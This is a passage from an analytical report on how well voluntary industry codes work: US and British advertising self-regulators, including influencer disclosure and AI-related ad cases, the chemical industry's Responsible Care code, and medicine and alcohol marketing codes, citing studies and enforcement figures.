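The American advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971, along with an appeal body, the National Advertising Review Board (NARB). The nonprofit BBB National Programs runs both. The industry acted partly under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). John Villafranco, a lawyer who led an industry review of the NAD, said in Kelley Drye's 2015 interview *Ad Cops After Four Decades* that the FTC had made "veiled threats" to step up enforcement if advertisers did not police themselves.

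Companies, trade associations and consumers can bring challenges, and the NAD also opens cases itself, according to BBB National Programs' *Advertising Self-Regulation*. In one recent case, Procter & Gamble, the maker of Pampers, challenged the advertising of Rascals, a rival diaper brand.

Villafranco's review group described the NAD's procedure in the American Bar Association's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*. The challenger pays a fee and sends a short complaint identifying the claims it disputes. The advertiser then has the burden of supporting those claims with evidence. Both sides submit written arguments, and the NAD meets each of them separately. Neither can demand the other's documents or question its witnesses under oath.

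The NAD then publishes a decision. In April 2025 it decided that Rascals should change or drop the disputed claims. An advertiser that disagrees can appeal to a NARB panel of five people from advertisers, agencies and universities, but appeals rarely succeed. The panels heard eight appeals in 2025 and upheld the NAD every time, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2024 they heard five, overturned one decision and upheld another only in part.

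The NAD's decision is only a recommendation. The advertiser states whether it will comply, and a challenger who later finds the old claims still running can ask the NAD to check. The NAD checked on Rascals and in November referred the company to the government. Most referrals go to the FTC. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025), the NAD also reports such ads to social media platforms, which can remove them under their own policies.

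Some companies go through the process repeatedly. The 2025 case list has eleven entries for challenges to T-Mobile's advertising. In January the NAD decided two cases that AT&T had brought over T-Mobile's wireless plans. It reviewed T-Mobile's compliance with both decisions in October and with one again in December, when it also referred T-Mobile to the government in a separate AT&T case.

| NAD cases | 2024 | 2025 |
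|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | 128 | 143 |
| Brought by competitors | 101 | 106 |
| Opened by the NAD itself | 24 | 34 |
| Brought by public interest groups | 3 | 3 |
| Brought by consumers | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance reviews (included above) | 24 | 24 |
| Referred to the government | 9 | 12 |

In 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD) found every disputed claim supported in only 6 of the 92 cases it closed with a finding on the claims. This does not mean that most American advertising is misleading, because companies pay to bring challenges they expect to win.

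### Participation and referrals

Villafranco put the participation rate in NAD cases at over 90%. BBB National Programs' *50 Years of Advertising Industry Self-Regulation* gives a similar figure for compliance with the NAD's recommendations in its first 3,300 cases, up to the late 1990s. Recent numbers are consistent with both, as 8 of the 119 cases closed in 2025 (about 7%), excluding compliance reviews, ended in a referral.

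These figures come from people with a stake in the system. Villafranco's group had 59 members, made up of lawyers, companies and trade associations, and none came from a consumer group. The president of the council that oversaw the NAD had asked the group to do the work. A promise to comply is also weaker evidence than a changed ad, as T-Mobile's four compliance reviews in one year suggest.

The NAD cannot fine anybody, so most of its power to deter comes from the FTC. If the FTC finds that an ad broke the law, its order can bind the company for 20 years or more, and breaking the order can bring heavy penalties. This makes L large in the deterrence condition, but only if the FTC acts on the NAD's referrals.

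In BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019), Alexander Goldman, a lawyer on the staff of the National Advertising Division (NAD), tallied how the FTC had closed NAD referrals in two periods.

| Outcome | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser returned to the NAD | 9 | 4 |
| Advertiser changed or dropped the ad | 5 | 9 |
| FTC investigated, then took no further action | 1 | 2 |
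| FTC took no action | 4 | 4 |
| Closed referrals | 19 | 19 |

Goldman concluded that the FTC had resolved 15 of 19 referrals, or 79%, in each of the two-year periods. He wanted to persuade advertisers to cooperate, and his count is generous. An advertiser that returns to the NAD has agreed only to a review, not to change its ad. Goldman also left out cases that were still open and those in which the FTC had no jurisdiction. The NAD made about 12 referrals a year between 2013 and 2020, so he may have omitted about five from each period. If the FTC resolved none of those, its rate would fall to about 63%.

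Even that would be a serious threat to a national brand. In May 2018 the NAD referred Conair for calling its Cuisinart line "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen", and the company dropped the claim within about two months. Advertisers who fight can lose more. COORGA Nutraceuticals, which claimed that its supplement eliminated grey hair, ended up in federal court, and almost three years after the referral the defendants agreed to pay $391,335.

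About two-thirds of the advertisers referred to the FTC in 2017–18 had never taken part in an NAD case, and the share was slightly higher in the earlier period. Companies that know the system mostly cooperate with it, and the FTC mainly helps by bringing in newcomers who would otherwise ignore the NAD's letters.

Referrals then fell to an average of five a year in 2021–24, which BBB National Programs called "a positive sign". But there were nine in 2024 and twelve in 2025, so the number is back at its old average. The FTC posts its replies, more than 100 since 2006, so anyone could extend Goldman's count to see whether the agency's response has changed.

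Taking part also has a drawback. NAD decisions set out the evidence in detail, and advertisers fear that consumer class-action lawyers use them as "road maps". The review group therefore wanted shorter decisions, private settlements and a plain summary instead of a press release. The NAD would issue press releases only about companies that refused to take part or comply. That would reward cooperation, but it would also weaken publicity, the only penalty the NAD can impose without outside help.

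### Ads that nobody challenges

A high compliance rate in its cases doesn't measure what happens to misleading ads the NAD never reviews. As a hypothetical example, if American companies ran 1,000 misleading national ads a year, competitors challenged 100 of them, and 95 of those advertisers complied, the compliance rate would be 95%. But the system would have corrected less than 10% of the misleading ads.

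Competitors complain when a claim costs them sales. They have less reason to complain about a claim that every company in the trade makes, or about a deception that takes customers from no particular company. Consumers can also complain, but the National Advertising Division closed no cases brought by consumers in 2024 or 2025.

The NAD's own monitoring is supposed to fill the gap. It looks for ads that target vulnerable people, for instance, or make claims that buyers cannot check. In 2025, 12 of the cases the NAD opened through monitoring concerned influencers, 9 health and 4 AI. The NAD had only a director and six or seven lawyers in 2015, and a sizeable minority of the review group wanted it to stop opening its own cases and hear only competitors' complaints.

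The NAD's influencer cases have helped settle who is responsible for disclosing a payment. In 2025 it examined posts by the comedian Kevin Hart and opened related cases against the sportswear company Fabletics and the bank JPMorgan Chase. It decided that all three needed to change their advertising. But the NAD has not measured how many other influencers disclose their payments.

BBB National Programs is also setting up an institute to train and certify influencers. Edelman's results for privacy seals are a reason to check whether certified influencers disclose sponsorships more often than others before trusting the certificate.

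### Claims about AI

The NAD opened its first inquiries involving AI in 2024. Google removed a demonstration video from its public listings because the video misrepresented how quickly and easily its AI tool worked. AI-Pro.org, which sells access to AI tools, changed ads that could have confused buyers about whose product they were getting.

The 2025 cases involved larger claims and better-known products. Microsoft had cited a study to show that its Copilot assistant made people more productive, but the study measured only how productive they felt. The NAD recommended changing the claim. It also found fault with Apple for implying that some features of Apple Intelligence were available when they were not. Two cases concerned baby monitors marketed as using AI.

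These cases were about companies' claims for their AI products, and none depended on whether AI had made the ad. An ad showing an AI-generated customer praising a product would presumably break the same rules as one showing an actor posing as a customer, but a competitor or the NAD's small staff would first have to notice the fake.

### How Britain's system works

The British advertising industry set up its system in 1961. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether ads comply with it. The code covers all advertisers, including influencers, whether or not they belong to an industry body.

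Advertisers fund the ASA through a levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space and 0.2% on some direct mail. A separate body collects the money, so the ASA, unlike TRUSTe, does not depend on fees from the companies it judges. But the system needs the industry's continuing goodwill. The ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that changes in advertising had created a "funding challenge".

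Complaining to the ASA is free, according to its *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*. In 2025 it resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads, and the great majority of the complaints came from the public.

Like the NAD, the ASA cannot fine anyone. Its usual sanction is a published ruling that an ad must not appear again. If the advertiser persists, the ASA can ask media companies to refuse its ads. It can also ask social media platforms to remove posts, and it can name repeat offenders on its website.

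Since 2013, the ASA's legal backstop for misleading advertising has been Trading Standards, the local authority service that enforces consumer law. When the ASA referred the ticket resale site Viagogo over misleading prices, Trading Standards could seek fines or up to two years in prison, according to RPC's *ASA refers Viagogo to Trading Standards for misleading advertising*. But Trading Standards decides for itself whether to investigate, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*. The ASA's *Compliance update* describes the backstop as vital but not often needed.

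### Influencer advertising as a test

The British code requires ads to be "obviously identifiable" as ads. For an influencer, that usually means putting "Ad" at the start of a post or using the platform's label. Words such as "gifted" or "affiliate" are not enough. Since the label is either there or not, compliance is unusually easy to measure, and the ASA has checked it several times.

| Date of posts | What the ASA checked | Adequately disclosed |
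|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 5,732 ads by 122 Instagram influencers | 35% |
| July 2024 | Ads from the same 122 accounts | 49% |
| July–October 2024 | 769 ads from 212 randomly chosen Instagram and TikTok accounts | 57% |
| November 2025 | 276 travel ads on Instagram and TikTok | 20% |

The first check, in the ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2021), covered 122 influencers. The ASA chose most of them because it had already contacted them about undisclosed ads, so they were not a representative sample of British influencers. ASA staff reviewed 24,208 Instagram Stories (posts that disappear after a day) posted over three weeks and classified nearly a quarter as advertising.

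The second report, the ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), used a random sample from a database of influencers with at least 50,000 followers. The sample included roughly equal numbers from each of 13 size bands, which overrepresents very large accounts. Researchers selected 3,734 posts from these accounts, and an AI model set aside 1,715 that did not look like advertising. Staff reviewed the remaining 2,019 and judged 769 to be ads, of which 438 made it clear enough that they were ads.

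The 57% figure could be too high. Staff gave influencers the benefit of the doubt when earlier rulings did not settle a case. The AI model also looked for signs such as discount codes and relentlessly positive language, so a paid recommendation without them, which would be among the worst breaches, could pass as an ordinary opinion. The figure could also be too low, because staff may have counted some sincere praise as advertising.

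In its annual report for 2025, the ASA compares the 57% disclosure rate with the 35% from 2020 and calls the difference "a clear improvement". But the 2020 accounts were chosen mostly because of earlier problems, so they should do worse than a random sample even if nothing has changed. A fairer comparison uses the same 122 accounts, where disclosure rose by 14 percentage points, though the ASA cautions that its method had changed.

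The random sample also gives a rough idea of how few breaches lead to a complaint. The 212 accounts published 31,998 posts in about three months. If the posts that staff checked were typical, some 2,800 of these were inadequately disclosed ads, or about 11,000 a year. The ASA received 3,566 complaints about influencers' ads in the whole of 2024. Even if every complaint had concerned a different one of these accounts' inadequately disclosed ads, people would have reported fewer than one breach in three. Britain has many more than 212 influencers, so the true share of breaches reported, r, must be far lower.

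### Whether naming offenders worked

After the 2020 check, the ASA wrote to all the influencers it had monitored and to some of the brands, and asked the influencers to promise to comply. In June 2021 it began listing on its website the influencers who had refused to promise or had broken their promise. The ASA planned to keep each name there for three months and to make spot checks.

Some influencers took little notice of being named. By January 2022 the ASA had named and then removed only four people, according to Clifford Chance's *The ASA introduces new measures for non-compliant influencers* (2022), and one reality television star had been on the list for more than seven months. That month the ASA bought Instagram ads to warn the public about six repeat offenders. They had 4.8 million followers between them, according to City AM's *UK advertising watchdog escalates sanctions against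 social media influencers*. If none of the six was among the four removed, the ASA had named at least ten people and removed at most 40% of them.

Being named on a regulator's website may do an influencer very little harm, because few followers will ever visit the page. Being named in ads aimed at those followers is a heavier penalty. Losing a brand's business would matter most, and brands have some reason to avoid offenders because the ASA holds brands and influencers equally responsible. However, the ASA's evaluations measure disclosure, not followers or contracts, so they do not show how much naming harms influencers.

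The rise from 35% to 49% among the 122 accounts is the best evidence that some part of the campaign worked, but the ASA claims only part of the credit, and there are other possible explanations. A group picked for bad conduct tends to look better later because some of its members were having an unusually bad spell when they were picked. These accounts also published far fewer Stories in 2024, 8,282 in three weeks compared with 24,208. In October 2020, Facebook, which owned Instagram, had also promised the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government regulator, that it would do more to prevent hidden advertising.

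Even if the ASA caused the rise, most of the effect probably came from its letters and monitoring, since it contacted everyone in the group but named only a few people. In 2024, accounts that had recently drawn a complaint or a sanction still disclosed less often than the random sample. This suggests that people complain about the right accounts, but that the ASA's attention does not quickly raise those accounts' disclosure to the average.

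The ASA could easily run a fairer test. It could write to a randomly chosen half of the offenders in its next check and compare the two halves a few months later. It could test naming the same way among those who ignore the letter.

The latest check gives little sign that general warnings are enough. The ASA's May 2025 report named travel as one of the worst sectors, and travel influencers and their agents had six months to read it before the next ads were studied. In the ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026), only 20% of travel ads posted in November 2025 made clear that they were ads, and 69% made no attempt to. The researchers chose these posts to study a known problem, so the 20% is not comparable with the 57%.

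### Scanning millions of ads

The ASA has tried to rely less on complaints. In 2012 it spent 5% of its regulatory resources on looking for problems itself and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025 the shares were 45% and 38%.

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) uses its Active Ad Monitoring system to collect ads from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencers' posts. AI models pick out those relevant to a topic and flag the ones that may break a rule. Staff then review the flagged ads and decide what to do, and their decisions help improve the system.

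The AI monitoring system run by Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) processed 28 million ads in 2024 and 59.6 million in 2025. It led to 68 formal rulings in 2025, or 23% of all those the ASA published, according to The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* (2026).

More scanning did not lead to more corrections. Advertisers changed or withdrew 22,383 ads in 2025 because of the ASA's work, 34% fewer than in 2024, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. All but 399 of those were ads for prescription-only medicines, which companies may not advertise to the British public. Outside that category the number fell by 84%. Advertisers may have become more careful, or the ASA may have chosen to concentrate on weight-loss injections and similar products. Either way, the number of ads scanned is a poor measure of enforcement.

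Scanning works best when the breach is visible in the ad, as with a banned medicine or a missing label beside a discount code, and less well when it is not, as with a payment that leaves no trace in the post. Complaints have the same weakness. To find a hidden payment, a voluntary body would need bank records or a leak from the brand, and it has no power to demand either.

### Ads made with AI

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) does not require advertisers to disclose that they used AI. Its code has no rules specific to AI and applies to ads no matter how advertisers make them. The ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* suggests that advertisers ask whether the audience is likely to be misled if the ad does not mention AI and, if so, whether a disclosure would clarify the message or contradict it.

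Labeling an ad as AI-generated does not correct a misleading claim. If a cosmetics company shows an AI-generated face with better skin than its cream can deliver, the ad still misleads viewers about the cream, even with a label. But a label could help when a deepfake is used only as a joke, or when viewers might mistake an AI-generated influencer for a real person. The AAPC bans deceptive deepfakes outright, whereas the ASA judges each ad by the impression it gives.

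The industry's own guidance, the Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026), takes the same approach. It recommends that companies decide whether to disclose AI use based on the risk of harm to consumers. PRSA's guide is similar, but in Britain the ASA can later overrule an advertiser and publish its reasons.

The ASA has ruled on ads involving AI, though mostly over taste and harm rather than deception. Its *AI and Deepfakes* describes a case against the underwear brand Stripe & Stare, whose ad showed a model in an unbuttoned top. Google's automated tools had produced the ad, but the ASA held the company responsible for it. Under the same guidance, a deepfake celebrity endorsement realistic enough to mislead people probably breaks the code.

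That warning is unlikely to stop a fraudster, perhaps based abroad, who uses a celebrity's face to sell a fake investment. The ASA depends on the platforms to deal with such ads, and it has been working with them on principles for promoting and enforcing its code.

### Whose complaints, and whose law

The NAD mostly serves companies, while the ASA mostly serves the public. A phone company that loses customers because of a rival's claim can afford to test that claim, and the NAD's lawyers can weigh studies that no ordinary viewer would know about. The ASA's cases start with what viewers notice or what its software can recognise. American consumers have the right to complain to the NAD about an unlabelled post but, judging by the case figures, hardly anyone seems to do so successfully.

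Both bodies get much of their force from the law. In the United States, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said, the FTC enforces advertising laws while the NAD enforces "advertising norms". National advertisers follow those norms partly because an FTC order could bind them for decades, and partly because they have brands to protect and lawyers who read the NAD's decisions.

The ASA also does well with companies of this kind. In one 2025 check, 96% of nearly 6,000 online alcohol ads appeared to comply with its rules. Influencers are harder to deter because anyone with an account can become one, many have no legal advice, and a Trading Standards office has little reason to pursue someone over a single unlabelled post. For most of them, the disclosure rule is close to an unenforced code, although the law also requires disclosure.

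That overlap also makes it hard to say what the code adds, because hidden advertising was illegal in Britain throughout the period of the ASA's checks. A change in the law could help to separate the code's effect from the law's. In April 2025 a new consumer protection act replaced the old regulations and gave the CMA power to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. If disclosure improves after the CMA begins to fine brands for hidden influencer ads, most of the improvement will be due to the law. Seven months after the act took effect, travel influencers still left four in five ads without a proper label, so the CMA's power to fine was not enough by itself to make them comply.

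## Industry codes audited by outsiders: chemicals, alcohol and medicines

A code's own effect is easier to isolate in the American chemical industry than in British influencer advertising. Only some chemical companies adopted their industry's voluntary code, but the same laws covered those that did and those that didn't. Both groups also had to report their toxic emissions to the government, which published them. The code concerned pollution and safety, not deception, but researchers have such good data on few unenforced codes.

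### A code with a "velvet glove"

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), launched the Responsible Care code in October 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox. No company could repair the industry's reputation alone, because people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish between chemical firms.

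Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. Its section on pollution, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. A firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel firms, but a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a firm for breaking the code.

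### Members and non-members compared

King and Lenox followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

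The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they also polluted more than similar firms, as adverse selection would predict. In a statistical model that controlled for size, sector and past emissions, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which also removed any lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time, members still did worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant.

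The second model's estimate of the code's effect rested on little data, because it came only from firms that joined or left during the study. Membership among the firms studied rose only from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox therefore concluded with some confidence that the code had not helped, but were cautious about saying that it had done harm.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could truthfully have reported great progress under Responsible Care. But the pace of improvement rose after 1990 only among non-members. Perhaps the code led critics to focus on firms outside it, in which case its main benefit came from companies that had never signed it. Members may have reported their emissions more completely than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison than they were.

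### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that this result could make the code look worse than it was if it had attracted firms that struggled to cut pollution, or better if it had attracted firms that would have cut it anyway. They also distrusted some of the data on plant size, which relied on a production figure that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

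They used instrumental variables, which here are influences that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose that Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what that plant emits. If plants that became members for such reasons pollute less than similar plants outside the scheme, the code probably caused the difference.

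This method does not work for firms with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used the firm's membership in the previous year, whether it had belonged to the association before the code existed, and how many similar plants took part.

Their working paper covered 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Most of the difference disappeared after the correction, and membership had no significant effect on average, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. When they divided the study into shorter periods, membership raised pollution by 7–9% in some of them, though these results were only weakly significant. Pollution per employee was falling by about 6% a year, so a rise of that size would have cancelled more than a year's decline.

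The published version of the study, which covered 3,278 plants, reported a larger effect. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, and its pollution relative to its size by 15.1%. The estimate is not precise, since it changed this much between versions. Past membership is also a questionable instrument, because long-standing members may differ from other firms in ways that affect pollution. The working paper's tests found no sign of this problem but cannot rule it out. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution in its first decade.

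Some firms could still have taken the code seriously despite the average result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group and found significant reductions in pollution at only about 1% of members' plants, mostly plants that had polluted heavily beforehand. They also estimated that if the 884 plants outside the scheme in 1999 had joined, pollution relative to size would have risen significantly at 377 and fallen at 17. Regulators may have inspected members less, or firms may have treated membership as a substitute for cleaning up, but the study did not test either explanation.

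The code did seem to help the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had pointed out that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem, without reducing the problem.

### Fewer accidents

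The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction from an implied rate of about 4.3. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% of that rate. Even the smaller reduction saved an estimated $180 million a year.

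This is some of the best evidence that a code without penalties can change conduct. Responsible Care may have worked better for accidents than for emissions because a company that has an explosion loses its own equipment, may lose its own workers and appears in the news. It already wants to prevent explosions, so a code that spreads good practice is useful to it. Routine emissions do the company little harm and attract less notice. Deception is more like emissions, because the deceiver profits while other people are harmed, often without knowing it.

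### What certification added

King and Lenox suggested that a code needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate and sanction members. From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by independent auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the scheme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

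The second result is consistent with the earlier finding on accidents, since Li and her colleagues measured only what certification added to an existing code. Accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. But the more likely reason for both results is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution and safety, and did not set limits on its emissions. A company could therefore pass without polluting less.

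Chris Jahn, president of the American Chemistry Council (ACC), credited the industry's code, Responsible Care, with making members "safer and cleaner than ever before". The ACC put its members' worker safety record at four times better than that of manufacturing as a whole and three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) lists more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall since 2017 in the most serious category of process safety failures.

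These figures may be accurate, but they are not evidence that the code caused the improvement, because members tend to be large firms, which could have better safety records for other reasons. The American Chemistry Council's *Protecting the Environment* also reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by just under 2% between 2017 and 2022. This does not prove that the code failed, since non-members' emissions may have risen more. According to the Council's *Measuring our progress to enhance our performance*, members began reporting additional emissions data in 2024, which could help researchers repeat the comparison for the period since 2010.

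### Medicines advertising in Britain and Sweden

Codes on marketing medicines deal directly with deception. In Britain and Sweden, government regulators leave much of the policing of drug advertising to bodies set up by the industry's trade associations. These bodies publish their rulings, and Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) collected nine years of them in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*.

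| 2004–2012 | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Serious cases | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Average charges per year, 2009–12 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales, 2009–12 | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

Sweden has less than a sixth of Britain's population but recorded almost as many breaches. The reason is probably closer monitoring more than worse behaviour by Swedish companies. They had to send copies of their advertising to an examiner, who checked it and started nearly half of all cases. The British body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), was also supposed to monitor advertising, but only two of its cases in nine years came from this monitoring. Most of the others began with a complaint from outside, and the rest usually with press criticism,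 a company's own admission or an alleged breach of an earlier promise.

Misleading claims were the most common breach in both countries, but some companies also disguised promotion as independent information. In 2009 the PMCPA ruled that Novo Nordisk had promoted its diabetes drug Victoza before it was licensed. The company had passed off sponsored meetings as scientific ones and a paid-for insert in a medical journal as an independent supplement. A professor had also promoted Victoza at a diabetes meeting without disclosing a financial relationship with the company.

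Many companies broke the code again after a ruling. Forty-six committed at least one serious breach, and seven committed more than ten each, led by Pfizer with 19 and Bayer with 16. In Sweden, Bayer kept advertising its impotence drug Levitra as fast-acting despite three successive rulings against the claim. All seven were among the world's largest drug companies, so they presumably advertised more and had more chances to break the rules. Without a count of each company's advertisements, nobody can tell whether they were more careless than smaller firms.

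The charges were far too small to deter companies. British companies paid about €51 in charges for every €1 million of medicines they sold. Zetterqvist and her colleagues cite an estimate that drug companies in the United States spent 9% of their sales revenue on promotion, which would be €90,000 on the same sales. The British and Swedish charges were meant to cover the cost of running the system, not to punish. The PMCPA regards publicity as its main sanction, and in the worst cases it advertises its ruling in the medical press.

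In Sweden, the number of breaches per submitted advertisement rose by about 30% between 2004 and 2012. Total breaches fell by 23%, but companies submitted 41% fewer advertisements.

The British system has since become busier, but its penalties are much the same. According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, it received 262 complaints that year and issued 161 rulings, 55% more than in 2024. It found at least one breach in 58% of the cases that arose from complaints received in 2024, down from 65% the year before, and it audited one company in 2025. The PMCPA says 98% of its rulings were accepted by the parties or upheld on appeal. That suggests the rulings are sound, though companies also have little reason to contest a small charge.

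Rulings also come slowly. Complaints received in 2024 took an average of 52 weeks, about eight weeks less than those received in 2023, according to the PMCPA chief executive's summary in the *2025 Annual Report* (Fell, 2026). In July 2026 the PMCPA announced a serious case involving misleading information, with a notice to follow in the *BMJ* and the *Nursing Standard* that December (*Case ruled in breach of Clause 2*, 2026). The complaint appears to date from September 2025, so doctors would read about the breach about 15 months after the complaint. By then an advertising campaign may already have had its effect.

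*Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* counts only 47 complaints in Canada over ten years under two codes, 40 of them from competing companies. Like the National Advertising Division in the United States, such a system deals best with claims that reduce a rival's sales.

### Alcohol advertising online

Alcohol companies promise not to advertise to minors. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* (Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 studies of how well such rules work online. In several, researchers opened social media accounts with a false age and tried to reach the brands' pages.

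The results varied by platform. In a 2014 British study, Facebook blocked an underage user from the official pages of five drinks brands, but the user could open more than 70% of the unofficial pages about drinks brands. YouTube let the user subscribe to all five brands' channels. In an American study a year later, every invented user, including the underage ones, could view and comment on alcohol companies' posts on Instagram and Twitter. Radoš Krnel and colleagues concluded that age checks were largely ineffective.

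That conclusion is limited because platforms have changed their age checks since most of these studies. The studies also mainly measured access and breaches of codes, so they do not show how much more young people drank as a result. The reviewers were not neutral, since their affiliations included Eurocare, an alliance that campaigns on alcohol policy. But anyone with a spare email address could have repeated the tests, so the findings are hard to dismiss as opinion.

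They look inconsistent with the 96% compliance that Britain's Advertising Standards Authority reported for online alcohol ads in 2025, but both could be right. If the authority judged ads mainly by their content, an ad could pass its check and still reach a 14-year-old.

### Why industry and independent findings diverge

The same split appears in research on food. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein's 2013 systematic review examined how much advertising for unhealthy food children saw after governments and companies adopted restrictions. Peer-reviewed studies found that levels remained high in several countries, while industry-sponsored reports found remarkably high compliance with voluntary codes. The companies need not have falsified anything, because they were measuring whether they had kept their promises rather than how much of this advertising children saw.

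An industry can keep a narrow promise without changing much. *Harmful Marketing*, a 2025 article, reports that American alcohol producers promise to avoid media in which more than 28.4% of the audience is under the legal drinking age, and that there is no independent oversight. Suppose that a football match has 10 million viewers, a quarter of them underage, and a music programme has 100,000 viewers, 40% of them underage. An advertisement during the match would comply with the code while reaching 2.5 million underage viewers, whereas the same advertisement during the music programme would break the code while reaching only 40,000.

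*Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* covers programmes popular with young people in 25 large American markets in 2010. Almost a quarter of the alcohol advertisements ran on programmes with an underage audience above 30%, the code's limit at the time. Full compliance would have removed these advertisements and cut young people's exposure to alcohol advertising on the programmes studied by a third. A limit of 15%, which scientific advisers had recommended, would have cut it by 54%.

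The choice of measure also affects how many breaches a company finds. The 2010 study used local audiences, and an advertiser that relied on national averages could have missed many of the same breaches. Responsible Care left even more to its members, who set their own goals and graded their own progress towards them.

Limits on audience share also do not restrict the number of advertisements. Young Americans' exposure to alcohol advertising on television rose by 71% between 2001 and 2009, although the industry had adopted the 30% limit in 2003. A report on compliance would not have shown this increase, much of which came from spirits companies buying more time on cable channels.

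Some Australian experts interviewed for *What should be done about policy on alcohol pricing and promotions?* pointed out that, under a system that relies on complaints, people keep seeing an alcohol advertisement until somebody has complained and a panel has ruled. Australia's alcohol code carries no fines, and four of the six members of the committee that oversees it come from the alcohol and advertising industries, according to *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*.

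Alcohol companies reply that they follow their codes and that self-regulation works better than law. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?*, a 2015 systematic review, compared these arguments with published research. It found evidence against the claim that companies follow their codes and strong evidence against the claim that self-regulation works well, or better than law.

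The companies argue more convincingly that they are responsible only for what they promised. A firm that keeps its ads out of programmes with a mostly young audience has kept its promise, and anyone who wants children to see fewer ads overall can ask for a law. This is reasonable unless the industry also cites its compliance rate as a reason not to pass such a law, because the rate does not measure how many ads children see.

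There is also little evidence that a law would work better online than an industry code. Nearly all the studies that Radoš Krnel and colleagues describe tested industry codes, because few countries had developed legal limits on digital alcohol advertising. Researchers could make this comparison if a country introduced such limits and someone had measured what young people saw beforehand.

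## Experiments on whether reading a code changes decisions

The studies of Responsible Care measured chemical plants' emissions but not whether anyone at the plants had read the code. Experiments test the effect of reading a code more directly. Researchers randomly choose who sees a code, give everyone the same decisions to make, and compare the answers. This random assignment keeps adverse selection from distorting the result.

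Most of the results are discouraging for codes. In the most careful tests, showing people a code or reminding them of their morals made little or no measurable difference. But the main test on a technical profession was too small to detect a modest effect, and it measured only what people said they would do.

### Testing the computing profession's code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, describes its code as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In 2018, ACM updated the code for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

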